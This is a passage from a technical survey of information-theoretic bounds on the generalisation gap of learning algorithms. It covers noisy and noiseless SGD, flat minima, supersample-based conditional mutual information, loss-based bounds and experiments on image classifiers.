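Pensia and colleagues consider step sizes of c/t with noise variance equal to the step size. If c = 0.1 and gradient norms are at most L = 10, then 100,000 steps leak at most 60 nats about the training data, and with 50,000 examples the bound on the generalisation gap in error rate is 0.025. If the step size stays at 0.1, every step can leak 5 nats and the bound is 2.2. But even with the shrinking variances, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of 1.1 per weight, which is larger than most weights in a typical trained network.

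The argument extends to momentum, where each step also depends on a running average of earlier gradients. Pensia and colleagues treat that average as d extra parameters with their own noise, which doubles the bound on the information. The noise must have a density but need not be Gaussian. Noise that always lies on the surface of a sphere, for example, has no density, so the information is infinite again.

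A bound on the information in the whole path can be much larger than the information in the final value. Suppose the learner from the last example, which moves a tenth of the way to the mean of 100 numbers, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step. After 1,000 steps, the final value carries 0.087 nats about the data, because fresh noise obscures earlier steps. The full path carries 1.2 nats, since an observer could average the noise away. Summing the information each step could reveal on its own gives 5.0 nats, and this total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

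Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, avoid this growth. They study the limit of infinitely small steps on the full training loss, with the weights either confined to a box or held back by weight decay. Run for long enough, this process samples from the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature β. At every moment, the divergence of the current distribution of weights from that Gibbs posterior is no larger than it was at the start, by the data-processing inequality. If training starts from the prior Q itself, it follows that

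D(P(W_t|S)‖Q) ≤ β × (average training loss at the start − average training loss now).

The bound contains neither the training time nor the number of weights. A ten-class network that starts by giving every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3 nats. With n = 50,000 examples and an inverse temperature of β = 1,000, the bound limits the average gap in error rate to 0.15 on 95% of training sets. At β = n, the value Bayes' rule implies, the limit is 1.07, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. The temperature must therefore again be much higher than Bayes' rule implies for the bound to be useful.

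### How much gradients disagree

The constant L is the length of the longest gradient that any weights and any example could produce. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* points out that for deep networks L is very large or even infinite. Replacing L with the lengths of the gradients that occur in training would tighten the bound, but those gradients are also long for much of training. Length is also the wrong measure, because if every example has the same gradient, a step along it reveals nothing about which examples are in the training set, however long the gradient is.

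The paper therefore sets aside one training example at random and measures how well the remaining n − 1 predict each training step. The reference distribution is built from these n − 1 examples, the current weights and the positions in the training set that the batch uses. If the batch does not include the example set aside, the gradient can be predicted exactly and the step adds nothing to the bound. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, this happens in 499 steps out of 500.

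If the batch does include it, the forecaster replaces its gradient with the average gradient of the others. For a batch of size b, the error in the forecast is

ξ_t = (1/b) × (gradient of the example set aside − average gradient of the others).

The paper calls this error the incoherence of the gradients. The actual step and the forecast are Gaussians with the same variance and different means, so the divergence between them is η_t²‖ξ_t‖²/(2τ_t²), where ‖ξ_t‖ is the length of ξ_t. The sum of these divergences over the run limits how much information the weights contain about the example set aside, and averaging over the choice of that example gives a bound on the expected gap.

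In the paper's experiments on several data sets and architectures, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the gradient. Because the bound depends on the square root of the sum, it is about 10 to 100 times smaller than a bound based on gradient length, and it stays non-vacuous for many more passes through the data. However, according to the paper, SGLD has trouble reaching a very low training error at the settings where the bound is tightest.

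Later work refines both parts of the argument. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, let the forecaster use the path so far to infer which examples are in the training set. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) gives bounds for sub-Gaussian losses, bounded losses and losses known only to have finite variance.

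### Imaginary noise

Most practitioners do not use SGLD, because the added noise makes the training loss worse. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the noise can exist in the analysis alone. Let W be the weights that SGD returns and W̃ = W + N a noisy copy that nobody computes. Then

expected gap of W = expected gap of W̃ + rise in training loss − rise in population loss,

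where the rises are the average changes in loss when noise moves the weights from W to W̃. The general theorem bounds the gap of W̃ by √(2σ² I(S;W̃)/n), which is finite. The two rises are the price of the noise. More noise lowers the information but usually increases the price.

The threshold classifier with a training set hidden in its later digits shows how much hypothetical noise can tighten the bound. It had 1,000 examples, a generalisation gap of 0.0005 and a vacuous bound of 3.0. Noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ erases the hidden digits but changes a prediction less than once in a million draws. The information falls from about 18,400 nats to at most 13.5, and the bound falls to 0.082. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, the information is at most 2.0 nats and the bound is 0.031, while the penalty for the noise is still only about 0.00001.

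For SGD, Neu and colleagues add the noise in small amounts along the path, so that they can use the chain rule as in the proof for SGLD. There is one complication. The gradient at each step depends on the true weights, but the chain rule conditions on the noisy ones, which do not reveal the true weights exactly. This introduces a further term:

|expected gap| ≤ √((4σ²/n) × the sum over t of (η_t²/τ_t²) × E[V_t + Γ_t]) + |E[rise in training loss − rise in population loss]|

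V_t is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient, which is the average gradient over new data. Γ_t is the squared change in the population gradient when the noise accumulated so far is added to the weights. The corresponding bound for SGLD needs neither Γ_t nor the final term for the increase in loss caused by the noise, because SGLD adds its noise during training and the training loss already includes that increase.

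The inequality holds for every sequence of noise levels fixed in advance, so an analyst can use whichever sequence gives the smallest bound. With SGLD, however, changing the noise means training the network again.

The guarantees are weak, however. For a smooth loss and a single pass through the data in small batches, the bound does not shrink to zero at the classic step size of order 1/√n. With steps of order 1/n, it shrinks like n^(−1/3). Neu and colleagues compare these results with known bounds of order 1/√n for convex losses at the classic step size, and call their paper a first step.

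### Flat minima

Small imaginary noise of total variance v per weight, added to the final weights in the proof, raises the training loss by about v/2 times the trace of the Hessian there. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the curvature in all directions. At a flat minimum the trace is small, so the proof can use more noise for the same increase in training loss. Many researchers had suspected that flat minima generalise better, and the bound gives one reason why they might.

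Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, made the link explicit. They removed the term Γ_t, which grows as noise accumulates, by measuring every gradient against a fixed average. Assuming that the noise does not lower the population loss, they then chose the noise level that minimises the bound:

expected gap ≤ (3/2) × [(σ²T/n) × (the sum over t of η_t²V_t) × Tr(H)]^(1/3)

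Here T is the number of steps, Tr(H) is the expected trace of the Hessian at the final weights, and V_t is now the expected squared distance from the fixed average. Halving Tr(H) or doubling n lowers the bound by 21% if nothing else changes.

In experiments with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated bound followed the measured generalisation gap as the researchers varied the network's width and the share of random labels. When some labels were random, the spread of the gradients fell, rose and fell again during training, and the rise began at about the time the network started to memorise the wrong labels.

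Wang and Mao also based a training method on the increase in loss that the noise causes. The method minimises the loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. It raised the test accuracy of VGG16, a standard image network, from 72.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. This supports the idea that flatness helps, but it does not test the bound, which could be far from the true gap even if the method works.

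Curvature depends on how a network represents its function, which is a good reason not to treat flatness as the whole explanation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, the correct product is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Neu and colleagues deal with this by allowing a different amount of noise in each direction. At (10, 0.1), noise ten times as large in a and a tenth as large in b raises the expected loss by the same amount as the original noise does at (1, 1).

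A flat minimum can also generalise poorly. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, construct convex learning problems in which a flat minimum of the training loss has a high population loss, while a sharp minimum generalises as well as possible. Even a version of gradient descent designed to seek flat minima can end up at one that generalises poorly. This does not contradict the bounds for SGD, because their gradient term can be large at a flat minimum.

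Batch size is a more practical problem. Smaller batches tend to give flatter minima and better generalisation, but they also make the gradients noisier, which increases V_t. In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. As the batches got smaller, the measured generalisation gap shrank but Wang and Mao's bound grew.

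Their own method shifts the final weights before adding the noise, and the shift may depend on the whole run, including the data. In flat directions, the shift can move the weights most of the way towards their average over training sets with almost no increase in loss. This removes much of the variation that carries information about S. As batch size changes, the resulting bound changes in the same direction as the measured gap in cross-entropy, and it is only slightly above that gap.

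The close match is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of the bound's value comes from the penalty for the shift, and the mutual information term is almost zero. Calculating that penalty requires gradients of the population loss, which Peng and colleagues estimate from validation data. Anyone with such data could estimate the generalisation gap directly. Noise also has limits in theory. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) shows that for some convex problems, no Gaussian noise makes the bound useful for gradient descent.

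### Adam, heavy tails and larger networks

Practitioners often train networks with Adam, which scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients. Neu and colleagues left this case open because their proof requires step sizes that are fixed before training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications* (2023) extends the imaginary-noise argument to adaptive step sizes, including Adam, in a setting where the test inputs are available during training. Peng and colleagues' bound covers momentum and Adam in the ordinary setting because it allows each update to depend on all earlier steps of the run.

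*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) uses imaginary noise whose shape at each step can depend on earlier weights and gradients, for instance through running averages like Adam's. The shape then also carries information about the training set, so the bound includes an extra divergence between the noise used and a reference noise that does not depend on the data in this way. This term disappears only in special cases, such as when the shape depends solely on public information.

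Less has changed for heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are not extremely rare. The bounds for SGD contain the expected squared distance between gradients, so they are infinite if the gradients have infinite variance. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023) allows the added noise to have any distribution with a density, including a heavy-tailed one, but requires bounded updates. *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions* (2023) measures how much the result of training changes when one example changes, instead of using mutual information.

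These bounds remain difficult to apply to large models, mainly because evaluating them takes so much computation. *Understanding the Generalization Ability of Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023) partly avoids an explicit dependence on the number of weights by replacing mutual information with a related measure, which gives a bound that depends on the covariance of the gradients instead. But the expectations in these bounds are averages over training sets, so estimating them properly takes several complete training runs. Peng and colleagues trained six copies of ResNet-18 for every combination of settings and also needed estimates of curvature for each copy. Repeating that for a language model with billions of weights would multiply the already very large amount of computation needed to train it.

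## Bounds that use information about predictions and losses

Adding noise keeps I(S;W) finite, but the resulting bounds still include all the information the weights contain about the training set. Other bounds replace I(S;W) with smaller quantities, each of which leaves out information that has no effect on the generalisation gap. For some classifiers, the smallest of these quantities determines the gap exactly.

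### One example at a time

The general form of the individual-sample bound described earlier, from *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, is the average over i of √(2σ² I(W;Z_i)). It holds because the expected gap is an average of n terms, each the difference between the expected loss of W on Z_i and on an independent example. Each difference depends only on the joint distribution of W and Z_i, so information that W contains only about combinations of examples does not affect the gap. Suppose W records only whether the number of 1s among n coin-flip labels is odd or even. For n ≥ 2, I(S;W) is 0.693 nats, but W contains no information about any single example, so the expected gap is zero.

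The bound based on individual examples is never worse than the one based on I(S;W). The examples are independent, so knowing the earlier ones cannot reduce the information that W gives about Z_i. By the chain rule, the n individual terms therefore add up to at most I(S;W). Because the square root is concave, the average of their square roots is at most the square root of their average, which is at most √(I(S;W)/n). *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to random subsets of m examples. The bound never shrinks as m grows, so single examples are the best choice.

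The mean of n draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 is a good test, because I(S;W) is infinite but the gap under squared error is exactly 2/n. The mean carries (1/2) log(n/(n − 1)) nats about any one draw, or about 1/(2n). Squared error has too heavy an upper tail to be sub-Gaussian, but bounding a positive gap requires control of the lower tail only. The resulting bound is about √(2/n):

| Draws | True gap | Individual-sample bound | Bound from excess loss |
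|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.143 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0141 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.00141 | 0.0000028 |

With a million draws, the individual-sample bound is about 700 times too large. The last column comes from *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023), which applies the same formula to the excess loss, defined as the loss of W minus the loss of the best fixed parameter w* on the same example. Subtracting the loss of w* does not change the expected gap, because w* does not depend on the data, but it removes most of the random variation. The squared error on a new draw varies by a constant amount however good W is, whereas the excess squared error has a standard deviation of only about 2/√n. The bound multiplies this standard deviation by the square root of the information, which also shrinks as 1/√n,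 so the product shrinks as 1/n.

This choice is close to the best possible. The Donsker–Varadhan formula holds with equality when f is the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. For the Gaussian mean, Wu and colleagues calculate that this logarithm is −1/2 times the excess loss, apart from a constant and a term that vanishes as n grows. Setting λ = 1/2 and calculating the remaining average exactly gives a bound of 0.02005 for 100 draws, compared with a true gap of 0.02.

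Wu and colleagues also give a more general condition on the excess loss under which I(W;Z_i), rather than its square root, determines the rate. They mention two other methods that give the right rate for the Gaussian mean: stochastic chaining, which adds up information at successively finer resolutions, and a PAC-Bayes-type bound that is exact for every n. The excess-loss approach is mainly a theoretical tool, because checking its condition requires knowing w*, which depends on the unknown μ.

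The individual-sample information I(W;Z_i) is easier to estimate than I(S;W), but estimating it still takes many training runs. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* used 5,000 independent training sets for a logistic regression with two features. I(W;Z_i) can also be infinite for a large network.

### The supersample

In 2020, Steinke and Zakynthinou found a way to keep the information finite for every algorithm. For the proof only, they draw 2n examples from μ instead of n and arrange them in n pairs, which together form the supersample Z̃. A fair coin flip U_i determines which example in the i-th pair goes into the training set, and the other becomes a test example. The training set still consists of n independent draws from μ, so the expected gap is unchanged.

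The conditional mutual information (CMI), I(W;U|Z̃), is the information that the trained weights W give about the coin flips U to an observer who already knows all 2n examples Z̃. The n fair coin flips have entropy n log 2, so the CMI cannot exceed this value, even for deterministic training on continuous data.

It cannot exceed I(S;W) either. The weights depend on the supersample and the coin flips only through S, so the chain rule gives

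I(S;W) = I(W;Z̃) + I(W;U|Z̃).

The first term on the right is the information the weights contain about the whole pool of 2n examples, and it can be infinite. This information is irrelevant to the gap because it does not help an observer tell which half of the pool the learner trained on.

The bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, as before. Fix the supersample, and let f be λ times the average test loss minus the average training loss over the n pairs. If the coin flips were independent of W, each pair would contribute a difference of at most 1 in size with a random sign. For a loss between 0 and 1, the n pairs would then add at most λ²/(2n) to the logarithm. Choosing the best λ and averaging over supersamples gives

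|expected gap| ≤ √(2 I(W;U|Z̃)/n).

The constant under the square root in the CMI bound is four times the one in √(I(S;W)/(2n)), so a smaller information term does not always give a smaller bound. For the learner that stores one coin-flip label out of 1,000, the CMI is 0.347 nats, half of I(S;W), because the two labels in the first pair differ only half the time. The CMI bound is still larger, at 0.026 compared with 0.019.

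A finite bound can also be vacuous. An observer who knows the 200 numbers in a supersample can work out from the exact mean which 100 the learner used. The CMI is therefore at its maximum of 69.3 nats, and the bound is √(2 log 2), or 1.18. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* describes CMI bounds as always non-vacuous, but this is not true of the square-root form.

### From weights to predictions, losses and loss differences

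Deterministic training of a network usually has the same problem as the exact mean, because each of the 2ⁿ possible selections leads to different weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid it by measuring only what the network's predictions reveal. If F_i is the pair of predictions on the two inputs in pair i, then

|expected gap| ≤ the average over i of √(2 I(F_i;U_i|Z̃)).

*A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) replaces the two predictions with the two losses. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) replaces the two losses with a single number Δ_i, the loss on the second example minus the loss on the first. Predictions are a function of the weights and inputs, losses are a function of the predictions and labels, and Δ_i is a function of the losses, so by the data-processing inequality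 the information about U_i cannot increase at any step. The bound stays valid because the proof depends on the model only through its losses.

Four artificial learners show what each step discards. Each trains on a single example, so there is one pair and one coin flip.

- **Hidden digits:** The classifier gives every input the same label but stores its training example in digits of a weight that never affect the output.
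- **Fox or wolf:** Every picture shows a cat. The classifier labels its training picture "fox" and every other picture "wolf".
- **Right or wrong:** The learner knows the true rule for a two-class problem. If its training picture has a certain irrelevant mark, which half of all pictures have, it returns the rule. Otherwise it returns the opposite rule.
- **Look-up table:** Labels are fair coin flips. The classifier stores the label of its training example and predicts 0 for every other input.

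The table gives the information about the coin flip, in nats, under 0–1 loss. The observer knows the supersample in every column except the last.

| Learner | Expected gap | Weights | Predictions | Two losses | Difference Δ | Δ, supersample unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden digits | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fox or wolf | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0 | 0 |
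| Look-up table | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.347 |

A bound based on predictions instead of weights excludes information that the network stores but does not use. This tightens the bound for the threshold classifier that stores its training set in later digits, which was 3.0 when based on I(S;W). Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm choosing from a two-class model class of VC dimension d, all 2n predictions together reveal at most the larger of (d + 1) log 2 and d log(2en/d) nats. Threshold classifiers have d = 1, so with 1,000 examples the limit is 8.6 nats and the bound is 0.13. Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the difference between weights and predictions to membership attacks, which try to determine whether a model was trained on a given example. Attackers who have the weights succeed more often than those who see only predictions, partly because they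 can calculate gradients.

The bound needs predictions on both halves of the supersample. Consider a learner that memorises its training examples and gives one fixed answer to everything else. Its test predictions never change, so a bound based on them alone would be zero even though the learner has a large generalisation gap. Using only training predictions can make the bound too large. If a network fits all its training labels, the observer can compare its predictions with the known labels and determine the coin flip for every pair whose labels differ.

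Predictions can still carry irrelevant information, as the fox-or-wolf classifier shows. The 0–1 loss is the same for every wrong label, so using losses instead of predictions removes the information about which wrong label was predicted. The overall level of the right-or-wrong classifier's losses still identifies its training picture. But both losses in the pair are always equal, so this level cancels in the gap, and Δ omits it.

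Δ_i and U_i are enough to calculate the expected generalisation gap, which is the average of the test loss minus the training loss. This difference is Δ_i when the coin flip U_i selects the first example for training and −Δ_i when it selects the second.

Wang and Mao also show that the bound need not condition on the supersample Z̃. Because U_i is independent of Z̃, I(Δ_i;U_i) is at most I(Δ_i;U_i|Z̃). Dropping the conditioning removes effects that depend on the particular examples, such as a positive gap on some supersamples that cancels a negative gap on others. When Wang and Mao trained linear classifiers on overlapping groups of artificial data in ten classes, only the unconditional bound stayed non-vacuous at every sample size they tried.

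These quantities apply to any learning method that makes predictions, including nearest-neighbour methods, which have no weights in the usual sense. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that if several independently randomised models vote, the combined prediction contains no more information about all the coin flips than the sum of the information from the individual models.

The square root still makes the bound loose, as another of their results shows. They call a deterministic algorithm β self-stable if replacing a training example changes the prediction on that example by at most β, in root mean square. By adding imaginary noise to the predictions, they bound the gap by 2.8 × d^(1/4) × √(γβ), where d is the number of outputs and γ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. With d = γ = 1 and β = 0.0001, this bound is 0.028, while a direct argument gives 0.0001. A model trained with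 Z_i replaced has not seen Z_i, so the gap is the average change in the loss on Z_i, which is at most γβ.

### An exact formula at zero training error

When a classifier makes no training errors, Wang and Mao's quantity gives its test error exactly under 0–1 loss. If the test example in pair i is classified correctly, both losses are 0 and Δ_i = 0, which says nothing about the coin flip. If the classifier gets the test example wrong, Δ_i is +1 or −1, and the sign shows which example was in the training set. The observer therefore learns log 2 nats with a probability equal to the test error, and nothing otherwise:

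expected test error = the average over i of I(Δ_i;U_i)/log 2.

Wang and Mao interpret this as a communication channel whose message is the coin flip. The message arrives intact if the classifier gets the test example wrong and is lost if the classifier gets it right.

At a test error of 0.1, the information is 0.1 × 0.693, or 0.069 nats per pair. Dividing this by log 2 gives a bound of 0.1, equal to the test error, whereas the square-root bound is √(2 × 0.069), or 0.37. The table also includes two bounds from Hellström and Durisi, calculated from the same information values.

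| Test error | Information per pair (nats) | Square-root bound | Linear bound | Binary KL bound | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The square-root proof allows for a loss difference of up to 1 in each pair, even when almost every loss is 0. The other bounds use the fact that small losses vary little. The linear bound limits the test loss to a multiple of the training loss plus the information divided by a constant, which must be below 0.37. The binary KL bound limits the divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the training loss and the average of the training and test losses. When the training error is zero and the information per pair is J, it limits the test loss to 2 − 2 exp(−J).

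The exact formula only restates the test error, because calculating I(Δ_i;U_i) requires knowing how often the classifier gets test examples wrong. It is still useful because an upper bound on any of the larger quantities also bounds the test error, without a square root. For the threshold classifier with 1,000 examples, the bound of 8.6 nats for the predictions implies an expected test error of at most 8.6/(1,000 log 2), or 1.2%. The square-root form gave 13%, and the actual error is about 0.05%.

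### Classifiers that make training errors

Most linear bounds for nonzero training error compare the test loss with a multiple of the training loss, such as 1.5 times the training loss. The loss difference Δ_i is not enough to make this comparison, because it is 0 both when the two losses in a pair are 1 and when they are 0. The test loss minus 1.5 times the training loss is −0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

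Wang and Mao therefore use another single number, the loss L_i on the first example in each pair. Let J be the average of I(L_i;U_i). For losses between 0 and 1,

expected test loss ≤ expected training loss + 4J + 4√(expected training loss × J).

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of training examples and 5% of test examples, with the same rates in every pair. Then J is 0.0075 nats, and the inequality limits the test error to 7.5%. The square-root bound, 2√(2J), limits the gap between test and training error to 24 percentage points, while the true gap is 4.

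For 0–1 loss, an exact formula also exists when there are training errors. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, which builds on 2025 work by Dong and colleagues, proves it for any algorithm whose output distribution does not depend on the order of the training examples. Let a be the expected training error, b the expected test error, and H(p) the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With the supersample in pairs, the formula is

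H((a + b)/2) − H(a)/2 − H(b)/2 = J.

The reason is that L_i equals 1 with probability a if the first example is in the training set and with probability b if it is not. The left-hand side is the information that L_i gives about whether the first example is in the training set. With a = 0.01 and J = 0.0075, the solution with b > a is b = 0.05. As with zero training error, J depends on the test error, so the formula is useful mainly for turning limits on information into limits on error.

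### Other ways to hold out examples

The same 2026 paper treats the paired supersample as one case of a larger family. A supersample in this family contains n + m examples, m of which are held out of training. The analyst may divide it into equal blocks and hold out the same number from each. The paired supersample has m = n and n blocks. If there are finitely many possible parameter values, letting m tend to infinity recovers the I(S;W) bound with one block and the individual-sample bound with n blocks.

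At the other extreme, m = 1 leaves out a single example. The observer then has only n + 1 possibilities to consider instead of 2ⁿ, which makes the information much easier to compute. But the bound can be far too large. For example, if the learner returns the average of n flips of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and the loss is squared error, the true gap is 0.48/n, but the leave-one-out bound tends to 0.58 as n grows. An observer who knows all n + 1 flips and the average of n of them can tell whether the missing flip was heads or tails, and so gains H(0.4), or 0.67 nats, of information however large n is.

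The paper fixes this by showing the observer fewer members of the supersample. This can only lower the information, because the choice of held-out examples is independent of the supersample. If the observer knows just one member, they can no longer work out the missing flip from the average, and the leave-one-out bound shrinks to zero as n grows. In simulations with coin flips, this version improved as m increased and eventually became tighter than both the individual-sample bound and the corresponding bound for pairs.

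The paper tests blocks of three examples, with one held out of each, on the problem of estimating a Gaussian mean under squared error. This bound was smaller than the individual-sample bound and the bound for pairs when neither used Wu and colleagues' change to excess loss. No choice of m and block size is best for every problem, and trying them all to find the best is generally impractical.

### Guarantees for a single training run

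The results so far bound the gap on average over training sets. Hellström and Durisi prove a bound that holds with high probability and depends only logarithmically on the failure probability δ, but it uses the divergence for all 2n losses jointly. They note that high-probability versions based on separate pairs are typically loose.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, use the data-processing inequality differently. They reduce S and W to whether the gap exceeds a chosen size. Let p be the probability that it does, and q the probability that it would if W were independent of S. The divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities p and q is then at most I(S;W). This gives the tightest limit on p that can be derived from q and the divergence alone.

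In the earlier example, with 100 nats of information and a target gap of at most 0.05 on 99% of runs, this inequality requires about 2.0 million examples. Xu and Raginsky's bound requires 8.0 million, and Bassily and colleagues' requires 2.9 million. The number still grows like 1/δ, as it must for a guarantee based on I(S;W).

### What the smaller quantities leave unexplained

One objection to these bounds is that they no longer measure what the parameters contain. The hidden-digits learner stores its entire training set, yet I(Δ_i;U_i) is zero. Liu and colleagues distinguish generalisation from privacy (whether the output reveals sensitive data) and from memorisation (whether the model has retained particular examples and could later reveal them). Unused digits matter for both privacy and memorisation because anyone with access to the weights can read them, so a low value of I(Δ_i;U_i) does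 not show that a model is safe to release.

Loss-based bounds are also less general. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* points out that they apply only to the loss used to compute them, whereas a bound on the information in the weights covers every suitable loss. A classifier can have no generalisation gap in error rate but a large one in cross-entropy, if it is much more confident about its training examples than about new ones. An analyst who has bounded I(Δ_i;U_i) for the error rate must therefore bound it again for cross-entropy.

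The loss-based bounds also explain less about training than the bounds for SGLD and SGD, which relate information about the training set to step sizes, noise and disagreement between gradients. The loss-based bounds treat training as a black box, so they do not show which features of training keep the information low. Wang and Mao leave open whether such bounds could also use the path that training takes.

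The bounds still hold for the generalisation gap, which is a difference between losses, and including information that cannot affect those losses only makes a bound looser. The information in the predictions or losses also sets a minimum on the information in the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Inception network fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels and misclassified 14.25% of test images. If that is its expected test error, the exact formula implies that the CMI of its weights is at least 4,900 nats. For the run with random labels, the minimum is about 31,000 nats. The true values could be much higher, up to the limit of 34,700 nats, but they cannot be determined from the losses alone.

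## How loose the bounds are on trained neural networks

Comparing one of these bounds with the actual generalisation gap requires training the same network dozens of times. Harutyunyan and colleagues did this for two image classifiers, and most later comparisons reuse their set-ups. With ordinary training, their prediction-based bound was about three times the measured gap on the harder task. With SGLD, a bound based on the weights was more than 20 times the gap. The evidence for language models is less direct. It consists of bounds for compressed models and measurements of how much language models can memorise.

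### Image classifiers

The easier task is to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They used Adam with a fixed random seed, so training was deterministic, which makes weight-based bounds useless. The training sets had 75, 250, 1,000 or 4,000 images. For each size they drew five supersamples and 30 sets of coin flips per supersample, for 150 training runs. The prediction-based bound was non-vacuous and fairly close to the generalisation gap even with 75 images. A network four times as wide, with about 3 million parameters, gave nearly the same results, including a gap of about 1% with 4,000 images. Changing the random seed from run to run also made little difference.

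The harder task was to fine-tune ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network already trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with SGD. The bound was about three times the generalisation gap with 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 images. With 20,000 images, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%.

Training with SGLD allows a direct comparison between the prediction-based bound and the weight-based bound that depends on how much the gradients of different examples disagree. After one epoch of fine-tuning ResNet-50 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the generalisation gap was about 0.02, the prediction-based bound about 0.1 and the weight-based bound about 0.45. The noise was still close to its highest level, which favoured the weight-based bound.

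On MNIST with SGLD and 4,000 images, the weight-based bound was lower than the prediction-based bound up to epoch 12, but then rose to very high values. The prediction-based bound followed the generalisation gap closely from about epoch 16, when test accuracy levelled off. The noise schedule helps explain this reversal. The inverse temperature stays at 100 for almost six epochs and then climbs to 4,000 by epoch 15, so later steps add much less noise and can each reveal more about the data.

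Hellström and Durisi repeated these experiments with information about losses instead of predictions. Their binary KL bound was clearly lower than the square-root bound on both data sets. With up to 1,000 MNIST images, every network reached zero training error, so they could also use the bound that divides the information per pair by log 2, which was the tightest. With 4,000 images, some networks made training errors, so that bound did not apply. They recommend the binary KL bound when the training loss is small but not zero. When it is high, they recommend calculating the square-root, linear and binary KL bounds and taking the lowest.

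Wang and Mao improved on the binary KL bound in both experiments by adding a second term to the information in single losses. In one version of their bound, this term measures how unevenly the training loss is spread over the examples, and in the other it measures how much the loss on a given training example varies between runs that include it. Both terms are zero when the network makes no training errors. Under SGLD on MNIST, the second version was looser than the weight-based bound only before the fifth epoch.

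It was feasible to run the experiments with linear classifiers 5,000 times per setting. With two separable classes, the first version of the bound almost matched the true generalisation gap. With ten overlapping classes, the binary KL bound never fell below 1, the largest possible error rate. Near-perfect training accuracy therefore accounts for much of the bounds' success on MNIST.

### Where the excess comes from

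Much of the factor of three for ResNet-50 could come from the square root. Suppose that the network makes no training errors, that 5% of images are hard, meaning that the network gets them right if it trained on them and wrong otherwise, and that its predictions reveal nothing else. About 10% of pairs then contain a hard image. The predictions for each such pair completely reveal its coin flip, so the pair contributes √(2 log 2), or 1.18, to the average, and the bound is 0.115. If every held-out image instead has the same 5% chance of an error, the predictions reveal only 0.035 nats per pair, but the square root inflates small numbers, and the bound is 0.26. The gap is 0.05 in both cases, and the measured bound of 0.16 lies between the two values.

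Information that has no effect on the loss matters less for prediction-based bounds. It doesn't matter at all in a two-class problem, because predictions and losses can be computed from each other given the labels. The improvement that Hellström and Durisi found on two-class MNIST must therefore come from the form of their inequality. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, losses can carry less information than predictions, so both the form of the inequality and the use of losses instead of predictions may have helped.

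The weight-based value of 0.45 also includes irrelevant information, but nobody knows how much, because the value is only an upper limit on what the training steps could reveal. By the formula √(I(S;W)/(2n)), a bound of 0.45 with 20,000 examples corresponds to 8,100 nats, whereas a gap of 0.02 requires only 16. The experiment does not show where the true information lies between these two figures.

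A small number of training runs is another source of error. Researchers estimate the information for one pair by counting how often each combination of predictions and coin flip occurs, then putting these frequencies into the definition of mutual information. A small number of runs nearly always contains some chance association, and because mutual information cannot be negative, these errors don't cancel. If a network's predictions on the two images are independent fair coin tosses, unrelated to which image it trained on, the pair should contribute nothing to the bound, but with 30 runs its estimated contribution averages about 0.3.

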